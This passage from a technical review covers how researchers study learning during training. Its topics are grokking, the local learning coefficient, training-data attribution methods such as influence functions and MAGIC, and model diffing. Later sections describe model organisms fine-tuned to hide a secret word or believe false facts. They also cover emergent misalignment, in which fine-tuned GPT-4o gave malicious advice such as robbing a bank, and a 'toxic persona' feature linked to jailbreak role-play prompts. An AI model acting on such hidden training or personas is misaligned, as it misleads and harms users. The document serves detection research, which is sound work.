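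Timing also depends on what researchers measure. The induction features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder mostly formed after at least 20 billion tokens, much later than Olsson and colleagues' induction heads. These findings may be compatible, because a head can apply a general copying rule before the model has separate features for the particular things it copies. A score can also jump without any one part of the model changing abruptly. In one controlled experiment, many heads improved gradually, and their combined effect produced the jump.

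### Grokking and progress measures

The clearest known case of slow internal change before a sudden improvement comes from small models that learn arithmetic. A model trains on some of the sums in modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The model soon gets every training sum right but does no better than chance on the rest. After a long period with no visible progress, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply, a pattern called grokking.

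Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how such a model adds after it has grokked. It represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and combines the angles with identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Because a full turn returns the hand to its starting point, the answer wraps around as it should.

Once they knew the method, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. A progress measure is a number, calculated from a model's internals, that changes steadily as a mechanism forms. For example, a researcher might keep only the waves this method uses and measure how well the model can still add.

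Such measures showed that the general method had been growing throughout the flat period, while the model still relied on memorised answers. The sharp rise, which could not have been predicted from accuracy alone, came when the general method took over and the memorised answers faded.

One explanation is that the two solutions compete. Training in these experiments includes weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the general method can handle all the sums with smaller weights than memorisation needs. This explanation also led to a new prediction that a model could lose its general method if it continued training on too few examples. Experiments confirmed the prediction, which makes the explanation more convincing than one that only fits the original curve.

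Language models see most of their text only once or a few times, while the arithmetic models see a small set of sums over and over. Barez and colleagues caution that the numbers from grokking experiments don't carry over to pretraining, but there too, a model can change internally before its performance improves. In BERT, the attention pattern appeared before grammatical ability jumped, and in another study the circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge seemed to have stalled.

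### The local learning coefficient

Nanda and colleagues could build a progress measure only because they already understood the finished mechanism. The local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't require such understanding. It measures how complex a model's current solution is by estimating how precisely the weights have to be set.

Take a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss, and count every nearby set whose loss is within some tolerance ε of that minimum. Together these sets fill a certain volume. As the tolerance gets smaller, the volume shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, describes how fast:

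volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

(The full formula can include an extra logarithmic factor.) With one weight, x, the volume is a length.

| Loss | Weights within the tolerance | Length | λ | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | x between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| x⁴ | x between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

When the tolerance becomes 100 times stricter, the first length shrinks tenfold and the second only about threefold. The x⁴ valley is flatter at the bottom, so more weights remain acceptable and λ is lower. A solution with a low λ is simpler in the sense that it needs less precision. In the earlier Bayesian formula for comparing a simple solution with a complex one, λ measures complexity.

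If a minimum curves like x² in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks usually have a much lower λ, because many different weight settings compute the same function.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a model with millions of weights. Researchers instead move the weights at random near their current values, with a pull back towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. The LLC is defined at a local minimum. A model in the middle of training hasn't reached one, so its LLC is an approximation.

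Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) of small transformers through training. The LLC curve changed direction at points that matched known stages of development, including the formation of induction heads. Researchers could therefore use the LLC to find stages they hadn't thought to look for.

Wang and colleagues took this further in 2025 by estimating a separate LLC for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads with the same function had LLC curves of similar shape, although the method used no prior information about those functions. The team also used the curves to find a previously undescribed circuit that handles multigrams, which are sets of tokens that often occur together but not always side by side, as in "not only … but also". Heads that had memorised many multigrams had a higher LLC than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or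 matching brackets.

The multigram circuit is the best argument for the LLC so far, because it was a discovery rather than a match with something already known. But estimating the LLC for single heads takes a lot of computing power, and researchers have done it only in toy models.

### What the total loss hides

A less compute-intensive way to find hidden changes is to examine the loss without averaging it over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 4 / 10,000 = 0.0004, which is too small to notice. If a model abruptly learns thousands of such skills at different times, the average loss curve can still look smooth.

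Chang and colleagues recorded a separate loss curve for each of one million tokens in each of five training runs, using text that the models had not trained on. The models learned common tokens, and tokens that follow common short phrases, earliest and most consistently across runs. They produced short repetitive phrases before longer coherent text. Some tokens' losses rose or fell suddenly at about the same point in every run, which suggests a stage of learning rather than an accident of one run.

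A single token's loss can change for several reasons at once, so Kangaslahti and colleagues split the curves further with a method called POLCA. It finds the main directions in which the weights move during training, then works out how much of each example's change in loss came from movement along each direction. Finally, it groups the examples whose curves look alike. The examples in some groups shared a recognisable skill that the model had learned abruptly, with no sign of it in the total loss. The researchers didn't have to name the skills in advance, but someone still has to look at each group and decide what its examples have in common.

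The way researchers score a model can also make steady improvement look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As the model's probability of getting each token right rises from 0.8 to 0.95, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from about 11% to about 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in performance came from metrics with a threshold. Some did, but later studies also found sharp changes in the loss, which has no threshold. It makes sense to check any reported jump against a smooth measure before looking for its cause.

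### Looking back and forecasting

Almost all of these results come from finished runs. Researchers already knew what the model had learned when they went back to the saved checkpoints and found an earlier sign of it. Barez and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of the evidence for early warnings, and it applies to both progress measures and the LLC.

A model has so many internal quantities that some will change shortly before any given event. Someone who knows when the event happened can find one of these and call it a warning sign. To test whether it predicts such events, researchers would have to choose the quantity and a threshold in advance, apply them to new runs, and count false alarms as well as successes.

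Even the weights are hard to predict. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested whether recent changes in Pythia's weights predict the next ones, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Small sets of weights, such as biases, were fairly predictable. The large matrices that do most of the computation were mostly unpredictable, apart from small groups of weights whose membership changed during training. In the 70-million-weight model, using the direction of the last change to predict the next one in these matrices was at times less accurate than chance. The researchers present the method as a way to study past runs.

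A few groups have made real forecasts. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to predict, before fully training a large model, which passages it would memorise. They based their predictions on smaller, fully trained models and on early checkpoints of the large model, both of which were cheaper than the full training run. The early checkpoints worked better. The researchers argued that avoiding misses matters most, because a missed passage means paying for a full model that then leaks private text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. By their own account, the forecasts weren't good enough, and Biderman and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2026.

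Memorisation depends on when a model sees a passage as well as how often. Models seem to memorise passages most readily about 10 to 20% of the way through training, possibly because they need some grasp of language before they can store exact text. They also gradually forget early passages that don't come up again.

Snell and colleagues had more success predicting abilities in 2024. When only large models can do a task better than chance, fine-tuning on examples of the task lets somewhat weaker models do it too, and more examples lower the threshold further. The team measured this shift in small models and fitted a curve to it, which they call an emergence law. They extended the curve back to no fine-tuning to estimate when the ability would appear without it. Using only small models, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

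This is a real forecast, and it doesn't require understanding the model's internals. But a factor of four is small when developers plan much larger increases. Someone must also name the ability beforehand and write examples of it, so the method can't predict an ability that nobody expected.

Chance also limits how well researchers can predict a run's outcome from a checkpoint. They can measure its effect by restarting a run several times from one checkpoint with the data in a different random order. Copies restarted early in training can end up with quite different solutions, while copies restarted later usually end up close enough that blending their weights gives a model that works about as well. At the early checkpoints, part of the outcome isn't settled yet, so no analysis of them could predict it. Comparisons of complete runs are more encouraging, since most models gain the same abilities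 at similar times, but a few runs differ a great deal.

A developer who trusted a forecast could act on it while the model was still training. Barez and colleagues propose that the developer choose something to monitor, set an acceptable range in advance, and respond if the model leaves that range, for example by changing the data or going back to an earlier checkpoint. The developer would then run further tests to check that the problem was gone and didn't return. Researchers have tried the individual steps, but no one has published a system that carries out the whole procedure on a large model.

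## Tracing behaviour back to training examples

A developer who sees a model going wrong partway through training may want to find and remove the data responsible. Training data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. People also use the term for a different question, which is whether text the model produced appears in its training data.

The training examples that contain a model's answer may not be the ones that most influenced it. Many training pages contain the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", so deleting one would hardly affect whether the model writes it. An example can also influence an answer without containing it. Barez and colleagues describe a model translating into Chinese a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog. One of the most influential training texts alternated English and Chinese sentences about a pop singer's career.

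### Finding a model's words in its data

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a public tool that searches a model's full training data for the words in its response. For OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, that means 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The search has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the data and isn't part of a longer match. A match has to consist of whole words and can't run on past the end of a sentence.
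2. Keep the most distinctive matches. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a match's tokens in the training data, so long matches and rare words give low scores. Two tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each match, chosen at random if there are more.
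4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how well they fit the whole prompt and response. Stronger colours mark the more relevant ones.

The first step relies on a suffix array, the sorted index that Infini-gram also uses. From each position in the response, the tool looks up all the text that follows. The full passage is usually missing from the index, but because the index is sorted, the entries on either side of where it would be include the longest match. One lookup per position is therefore enough. Tracing a response of typical length (458 tokens) takes about 4.5 seconds.

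A user can open the matching documents to see where a claim may have come from and whether the source looks reliable. In one case, OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The tool found the same calculation, including the answer, 210, in the post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the response. The model might have learned the phrase from another copy or from paraphrases, or put it together from common patterns. Short matches often happen by chance.

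A missing match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. It did well on passages of seven tokens but far worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable interrupts the match.

### Estimating the influence of one example

The obvious way to test whether a training example mattered is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every example is impossible for a large model. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, use the finished model to estimate the effect of leaving an example out.

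Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over n examples. Now give one example a little extra weight, ε:

new loss = average loss + ε × loss on the example

Each example already counts for 1/n of the average, so ε = −1/n removes it. At the new minimum, the gradient of the new loss is zero:

gradient of average loss + ε × gradient of the example's loss = 0

Before the change, the first gradient was zero. If the weights shift slightly, it changes by H × shift, where H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures that records how quickly each gradient changes as each weight changes. Writing g for the gradient of the example's loss at the original weights gives

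H × shift + ε × g = 0

shift = −ε × H⁻¹ × g

To estimate the effect on something the model does, such as its loss on a test sentence, multiply the shift by the gradient of that test loss:

change in test loss ≈ −ε × (test gradient) × H⁻¹ × g

A small case shows how accurate this is. Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on each number x is half the squared error, ½(x − θ)², so the average loss is lowest at θ = 3. There, the gradient of the loss on 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. Removing 6 means setting ε to −1/3:

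shift = −(−1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1

The formula therefore predicts an estimate of 2. The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

The formula underestimates the shift because it uses the curvature with all three numbers present. Removing 6 removes its third of the curvature, which leaves 2/3. Dividing the predicted shift of −1 by 2/3 gives −1.5, the correct answer. The formula is exact only for infinitely small changes in ε, and removing one number out of three is a large change. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted shift would be only 0.1% too small.

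### Why large networks need a different formula

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Developers usually stop training a large network before it reaches a minimum. The loss curves downwards in some directions and is flat in many others, so using H⁻¹ amounts to dividing by zero. H is also far too large to store, since it would have a billion times a billion entries for a model with a billion weights.

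Researchers usually replace H with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, G + λI. G combines how much each weight affects the model's outputs with how sharply the loss curves as those outputs change. For the usual language-model loss, G never has negative curvature. Damping adds a small positive amount, λ, to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.1, inverting the matrix in a flat direction gives 1/0.1 = 10 instead of a division by zero.

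This solves the numerical problem but changes what the formula measures. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) introduced the proximal Bregman response function to describe the new quantity. This function describes how the weights would change if the example counted for slightly more or less, while the weights and the model's predictions on the training data had to stay close to what they are now. That is more like making a small edit to the finished model than retraining it. For the three numbers, a damping of 0.5 would shrink the predicted shift from −1 to −0.67, even further from the true −1.5.

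The curvature is still worth estimating because, according to *Steering by Influence* (2026), correcting for it favours examples that affect the behaviour in question over examples that disturb the model broadly.

Even G is too large to store, so researchers approximate it. One method, K-FAC, handles each layer separately and describes its curvature with two smaller tables, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries, while K-FAC's two tables have two million in total. EK-FAC is more accurate but requires another pass through the data.

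In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function instead of retraining, so the check shows only that they approximated that function well. They also studied only pretrained models, so their results concern which responses a model could give before fine-tuning and can't explain why the finished assistant preferred one of them.

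### Adding up effects during training

Influence functions of this kind use only the final weights. TracIn, introduced in 2020, instead estimates what each example did while the model was learning. When the model takes a gradient step on a training example, the loss on a test example falls by approximately

step size × (training gradient · test gradient)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the training gradient is (3, −1) and the test gradient is (1, 2), this gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the test loss falls by about 0.1.

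In practice, TracIn calculates this at a few saved checkpoints and adds the results. If another checkpoint has a step size of 0.05 and gradients that multiply to 2, it contributes another 0.1, for a total score of 0.2. The calculation doesn't require curvature, but it leaves out what happened between checkpoints and how later training strengthens or cancels an effect. A later method, SOURCE, accounts for some of this by dividing the run into a few segments and estimating the curvature in each.

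Many of these methods also use formulas for plain gradient descent, but developers normally train language models with AdamW, which keeps a running record of recent gradients and scales each weight's step separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* To test it, they left one example out of one training step, continued the run as before, and measured the change in the final loss. They repeated this for many examples and calculated the rank correlation between the real and predicted effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

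For GPT-2, the correction raised the correlation from 0.372 to 0.734 at the largest step size tested. For Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, it raised the correlation from 0.330 to 0.665 at the smallest step size, but only from 0.156 to 0.276 at the largest. The formula treats a curved path as straight, so every step adds a small error. These errors are larger with larger steps and build up over a long run.

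*TRAK* (2023) started from an older method called datamodels, in which researchers train a great many models on random subsets of the data, record how each one does on a test example, and fit a linear regression to find out how much including each training example helps. TRAK needs only a few models. It treats each trained network as if its output changed linearly with its weights, which makes influence much easier to calculate. It compresses each gradient into a shorter list of random weighted sums of its entries to save memory, and it averages the influence estimates over the models.

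*Traceprop* (2026) points out that TRAK and EK-FAC both need one or two extra passes through the training set, which often take more compute than the fine-tuning they are meant to explain. Traceprop avoids these passes by saving a compressed version of each example's gradient during training, so a developer has to switch it on before training starts.

### A typical run and the run that happened

TRAK averages over several models because two runs on the same data can produce different models. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse two questions: what usually happens when developers shuffle the data and train again, and how each example affected one particular model. Examples used late in training tend to influence a model more, so an example near the end of the actual run may have affected that model strongly even if its average effect across runs is small.

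A developer choosing data for the next model would mostly want to know about a typical training run, but someone investigating why a released model behaves badly needs to know about the run that produced it.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) shows why the difference limits accuracy. Suppose half of all training runs without a certain document would end with a test loss of 2.0 and half with 2.4. The best single prediction is 2.2, which is wrong by 0.2 every time. Studying the data cannot remove this error, because it comes from chance. If researchers fix the initial weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, removing the document has only one possible result, which a method could in principle predict exactly.

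MAGIC calculates how the final loss would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example. It works backwards through the training run from the last step, much as ordinary training works backwards through a network's layers. At each step, it calculates how the examples used there affected the final loss, including their effects through all later steps. This requires the model's state at every step, so the method saves some states and recomputes the others.

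The result is the exact influence function for that run, computed without approximating the curvature. It is still a straight-line estimate, so for the numbers 1, 2 and 6 it would again predict 2 instead of 1.5.

In practice, each test example needs its own backward pass, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by combining many test examples in one pass and estimating their separate scores from a limited number of these combinations. They tested the method on a language model with 92 million weights.

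MAGIC also works only if a small change in the data has a roughly proportional effect on the model, which many standard training procedures don't guarantee. Researchers can adjust the procedure or begin the analysis after a few hundred training steps. If they begin late, they can't measure the influence of the data in the steps they skipped.

### Testing predictions by retraining

The usual test, the linear datamodeling score, works as follows:

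1. Choose many random sets of training examples to remove.
2. Add up the estimated effects of the examples in each set to predict what removing it would do.
3. Retrain the model without each set and measure what happens.
4. Calculate how well the predicted and actual results agree in their ranking, again on a scale where 1 is perfect.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data at a time, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma 2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. Its scores fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear estimate.

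In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with their own software. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, each time leaving out some of the data, and tested the predictions on 50 passages. TrackStar, the last method in the table, is an influence function that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets.

| Method | Part of the run it uses | Score |
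|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

This test follows Ilyas and Engstrom's design, which holds the training run fixed, so it measures the kind of prediction MAGIC was built to make. The other methods may predict a typical run better than these scores suggest.

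Fine-tuning is also much shorter than pretraining. *STRIDE* (2026) pretrained models of four sizes, the largest with 1.38 billion weights and 18.2 billion training tokens, and used 256 subsets of the data at each size to measure real effects. Its method beat the alternatives tested. TF-IDF, a standard measure of how many distinctive words two texts share, scored between 0.08 and 0.10, so similar wording was almost useless for predicting which data mattered. This is another reason not to treat an OLMoTrace match as a cause.

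The largest applications have had the weakest checks:

| Method | Largest model | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 52 billion weights, pretraining | Against the proximal Bregman response function |
| MAGIC | About 7 billion weights, fine-tuning only | One retraining without the selected tokens, one without random tokens |
| STRIDE | 1.38 billion weights, pretraining | Against 256 subsets of the data |

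For the 7-billion-weight test, Quirke and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data. The fine-tuning data was 130 million tokens, mostly hazardous biology text. They used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the model's knowledge of the subject. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The method clearly found tokens that mattered, although removing the top 10% is an easier test than predicting the effect of many different removals.

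Without a good control, a method can appear to work when it doesn't. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tried to trace a behaviour to particular reinforcement learning steps, and its methods picked out the right steps more than four times as often as chance. A control that measured only gradient size, and so used no information about the behaviour, did equally well. The methods had found steps where the model learned a lot, but not the attempts that taught it the behaviour.

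### What influential examples contain

Retraining tests show whether a method ranks the data correctly, but not whether its top examples make sense to a person. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on grammar and facts. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences containing a given grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model with the full data answered correctly, and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or fact.

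In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% did for sentences such as "There are few cars", but no more than 30% did for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". The share for reflexives was clearly higher in models trained on less text. BM25, the keyword search, found reflexives perfectly because it only had to look for a word such as "himself". For facts, the best influence function reached 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia.

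In the Wikipedia model, about two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places. The method may have favoured some of these. About a fifth of the top results were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of them contained a correct name. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to a scaling step that gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

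A sentence without the pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because it may teach the pattern indirectly. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) looked for such sentences across 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so at least some of them had taught the model the pattern. Models may also learn facts from indirect evidence. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting facts, accuracy on those that the Wikipedia corpus covered well fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%.

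The top-ranked training examples also depend on what the researcher traces. The loss on a sentence depends on its topic, grammar and style, so tracing the loss may find examples that match the topic when the researcher cares about tone. Barez and colleagues describe a method, Concept Influence, that traces a feature inside the model instead.

When no single sentence captures the behaviour, researchers can generate several responses, have another model score how strongly each one shows it, and trace those scores back to training examples. Jaburi and colleagues did this in 2025 for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Removing the data they identified reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and in some cases more.

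*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that helped a model most in past training may not be the best ones to train it on next. An example may have been influential because the model learned something from it, and repeating what the model has already learned would achieve little.

### Explaining the changes to individual neurons

Most attribution methods start with a behaviour and search for the training examples that led to it. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, an early experiment on toy language models, started with changes in the weights and tried to work out from them what the model had learned.

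The model had three layers and 12.2 million weights, and was trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text. At every step, the researchers recorded how much each example in the batch changed each weight, leaving out the very large layers that turn tokens into activations and back. The record took up 882 gigabytes. An earlier record of only the combined change from each batch had been too noisy to reveal any pattern.

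They kept the largest changes and looked for words that were unusually common in the training examples that produced them. Many of these changes affected weights in the same neuron. For example, one neuron in the last layer changed sharply when the model trained on text containing "war", "church" or "storm".

To check the connection, the researchers set the neuron's weights to zero. This switched the model's prediction in 56% of the places where it predicted "war" either before or after the change. The neuron also affected many other words, so "war" was only part of its role. Still, they could not have found this part from the finished model's activations, because the neuron did not stand out on "war" there.

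The method picked out 46 neurons and linked 23 of them to particular words, some only weakly. All 23 were in the last layer and made up about 2% of the neurons in the model's MLP layers. The researchers found no way to explain changes in the attention heads. Their search for unusually large changes would also miss a feature spread across many neurons, because learning it might change each weight only slightly.

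Storage is another obstacle. They estimated that a complete record for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would take up about 490 exabytes (490 billion gigabytes) before compression. They considered this affordable if it helped prevent deceptive alignment, but nobody has shown that such a record would reveal it.

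## Finding what fine-tuning changes

A developer can learn a lot about what fine-tuning changed by comparing the internals of two checkpoints, one saved before fine-tuning and one after. Researchers call this model diffing.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) suggests that explaining what fine-tuning changes should be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining and probably changes the model much less. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning leaves out what they share, such as knowledge of grammar and geography.

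Earlier studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens and redirects what a model already has, though Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. If fine-tuning does work this way, many of the changes will be old features put to new uses, which are harder to spot than new features.

### Comparing two models feature by feature

Crosscoders, which researchers also use to compare pretraining checkpoints, work for this too. Minder and colleagues trained one on the base and assistant versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights:

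1. Train the crosscoder on both models' activations from the same web pages and conversations. Each feature has a single strength at each token, but a separate direction in each model.
2. Compare the lengths of the two directions. If a feature helps to rebuild only the assistant's activations, its direction in the base model should have length zero.
3. Read the passages where the one-sided features are active to work out what they represent.

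The comparison in the second step uses a score between 0 and 1:

score = ½ × (1 + (length in assistant − length in base) / larger of the two)

A feature with length 2 in both models scores 0.5. If its length is 2 in the assistant but 0.5 in the base model, it scores 0.875, and if its length in the base model is 0, it scores 1. The team counted features that scored above 0.9 as belonging only to the assistant.

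### False positives in early crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced this use of crosscoders in 2024, found many features with no direction in the base model and suggested that fine-tuning had created them. Minder and colleagues showed that the crosscoder's own training can produce such a result for a feature that both models have. The cause is the penalty that keeps most features at zero:

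penalty = strength × (length in base + length in assistant)

If the base model uses a feature only weakly, keeping a direction for it improves the reconstruction slightly but adds to the penalty. Training may shrink that direction to zero, and the feature's contribution to the base model then becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. A shared feature with strength 3 and length 1 in each model adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared feature into a "base" copy and an "assistant" copy without increasing the penalty.

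To detect both problems, the team took each supposedly assistant-only feature and calculated what multiple of it best fits each model's activations. Multiples of 0.05 for the base model and 1 for the assistant would mean that the feature is almost absent from the base model, while 0.8 and 1 would mean that both models have it. Repeating the calculation separately on the rebuilt activations and on the error showed which problem had occurred. Most of the 3,176 features identified as assistant-only using the older kind of crosscoder were false positives.

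BatchTopK addressed this by replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. The limit averages 100 features per token, and two copies of a feature take up two of those places, where one shared feature would take up one. The limit also doesn't push weak directions towards zero. Most of the assistant-only features found this way passed the test.

These features also affect what the assistant writes. The team added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the assistant's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the resulting predictions came to the assistant's. Near the start of a response, the half of the features that scored as more assistant-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the older crosscoder, ranking features by the same score did not identify the ones that closed more of the gap.

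Some of these features respond to a false statement by the user, a question about the assistant's own feelings, or a request for an answer of a certain length. Several concern refusal, each with a different trigger, such as harmful instructions or stereotypes. About 40% of the assistant-only features activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the replies.

The crosscoder still misses a lot. Over whole responses, the reconstruction error carried at least as much information about the difference between the models as the features did. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. Barez and colleagues add that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, making an old feature look new. They recommend treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis to test.

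Comparing outputs may be enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model reads many pairs of responses from two models and summarises how the models differ. On many measures, this method did as well as a comparison based on a sparse autoencoder, and it found more abstract differences. Developers have more reason to examine a model's internals when its outputs don't yet show a problem, or when they don't know which questions would reveal it.

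### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

To check whether a tool can find a hidden change, researchers need models whose hidden change they already know. They fine-tune ordinary models to have some odd behaviour and call the results model organisms. Minder also led *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which tested a simple form of diffing on 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

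The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded middle-layer activations for only the first five tokens, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences across texts at each position. Differences that depend on a particular text mostly average out, leaving whatever fine-tuning added to the activations on every text.

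They then used the model to interpret that average. In one method, they gave it a prompt that repeats words ("man → man"), replaced the activations at the end with the average difference, and looked at which words it predicted next. For the model with a preference for cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In another method, they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

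To avoid relying on their own reading of such clues, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and had it work out what the fine-tuning was for. It could also send a few prompts to both models. Another language model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the investigator had | Prompts allowed | Found the general aim (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
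| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. When the team replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested. The loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, so the trace had been making their predictions on that text worse.

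Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents already made a clear difference, and with equal numbers the investigator could no longer reliably find the general aim of the fine-tuning. Mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

Ordinary assistant training covers many subjects and may leave no such trace. The team compared the base and assistant versions of three models and found almost nothing readable in the differences. They didn't have the real training data, so they judged the results against a public instruction data set. Fine-tuning three models on a broader range of material (images from medicine, food and remote sensing, and questions about them) left only faint traces, though the investigator could sometimes describe the training. The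 91% is therefore good evidence that diffing can reveal a narrow addition to a finished assistant, but little evidence of how well it would work on the rest of post-training.

### Features behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment, the effect that Jaburi and colleagues traced to training examples. After Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

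In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used diffing to look for the cause of this misalignment. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of bad advice about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

Instead of a crosscoder, they used an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text. Their search had four steps:

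1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, and record the average strength of every feature.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose strength increased most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it becomes malicious, and subtract it from the fine-tuned models to see whether they improve.
4. Read the text that most activates the features that pass.

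The ten strongest features had much in common. One, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Several others are active on sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them much less malicious.

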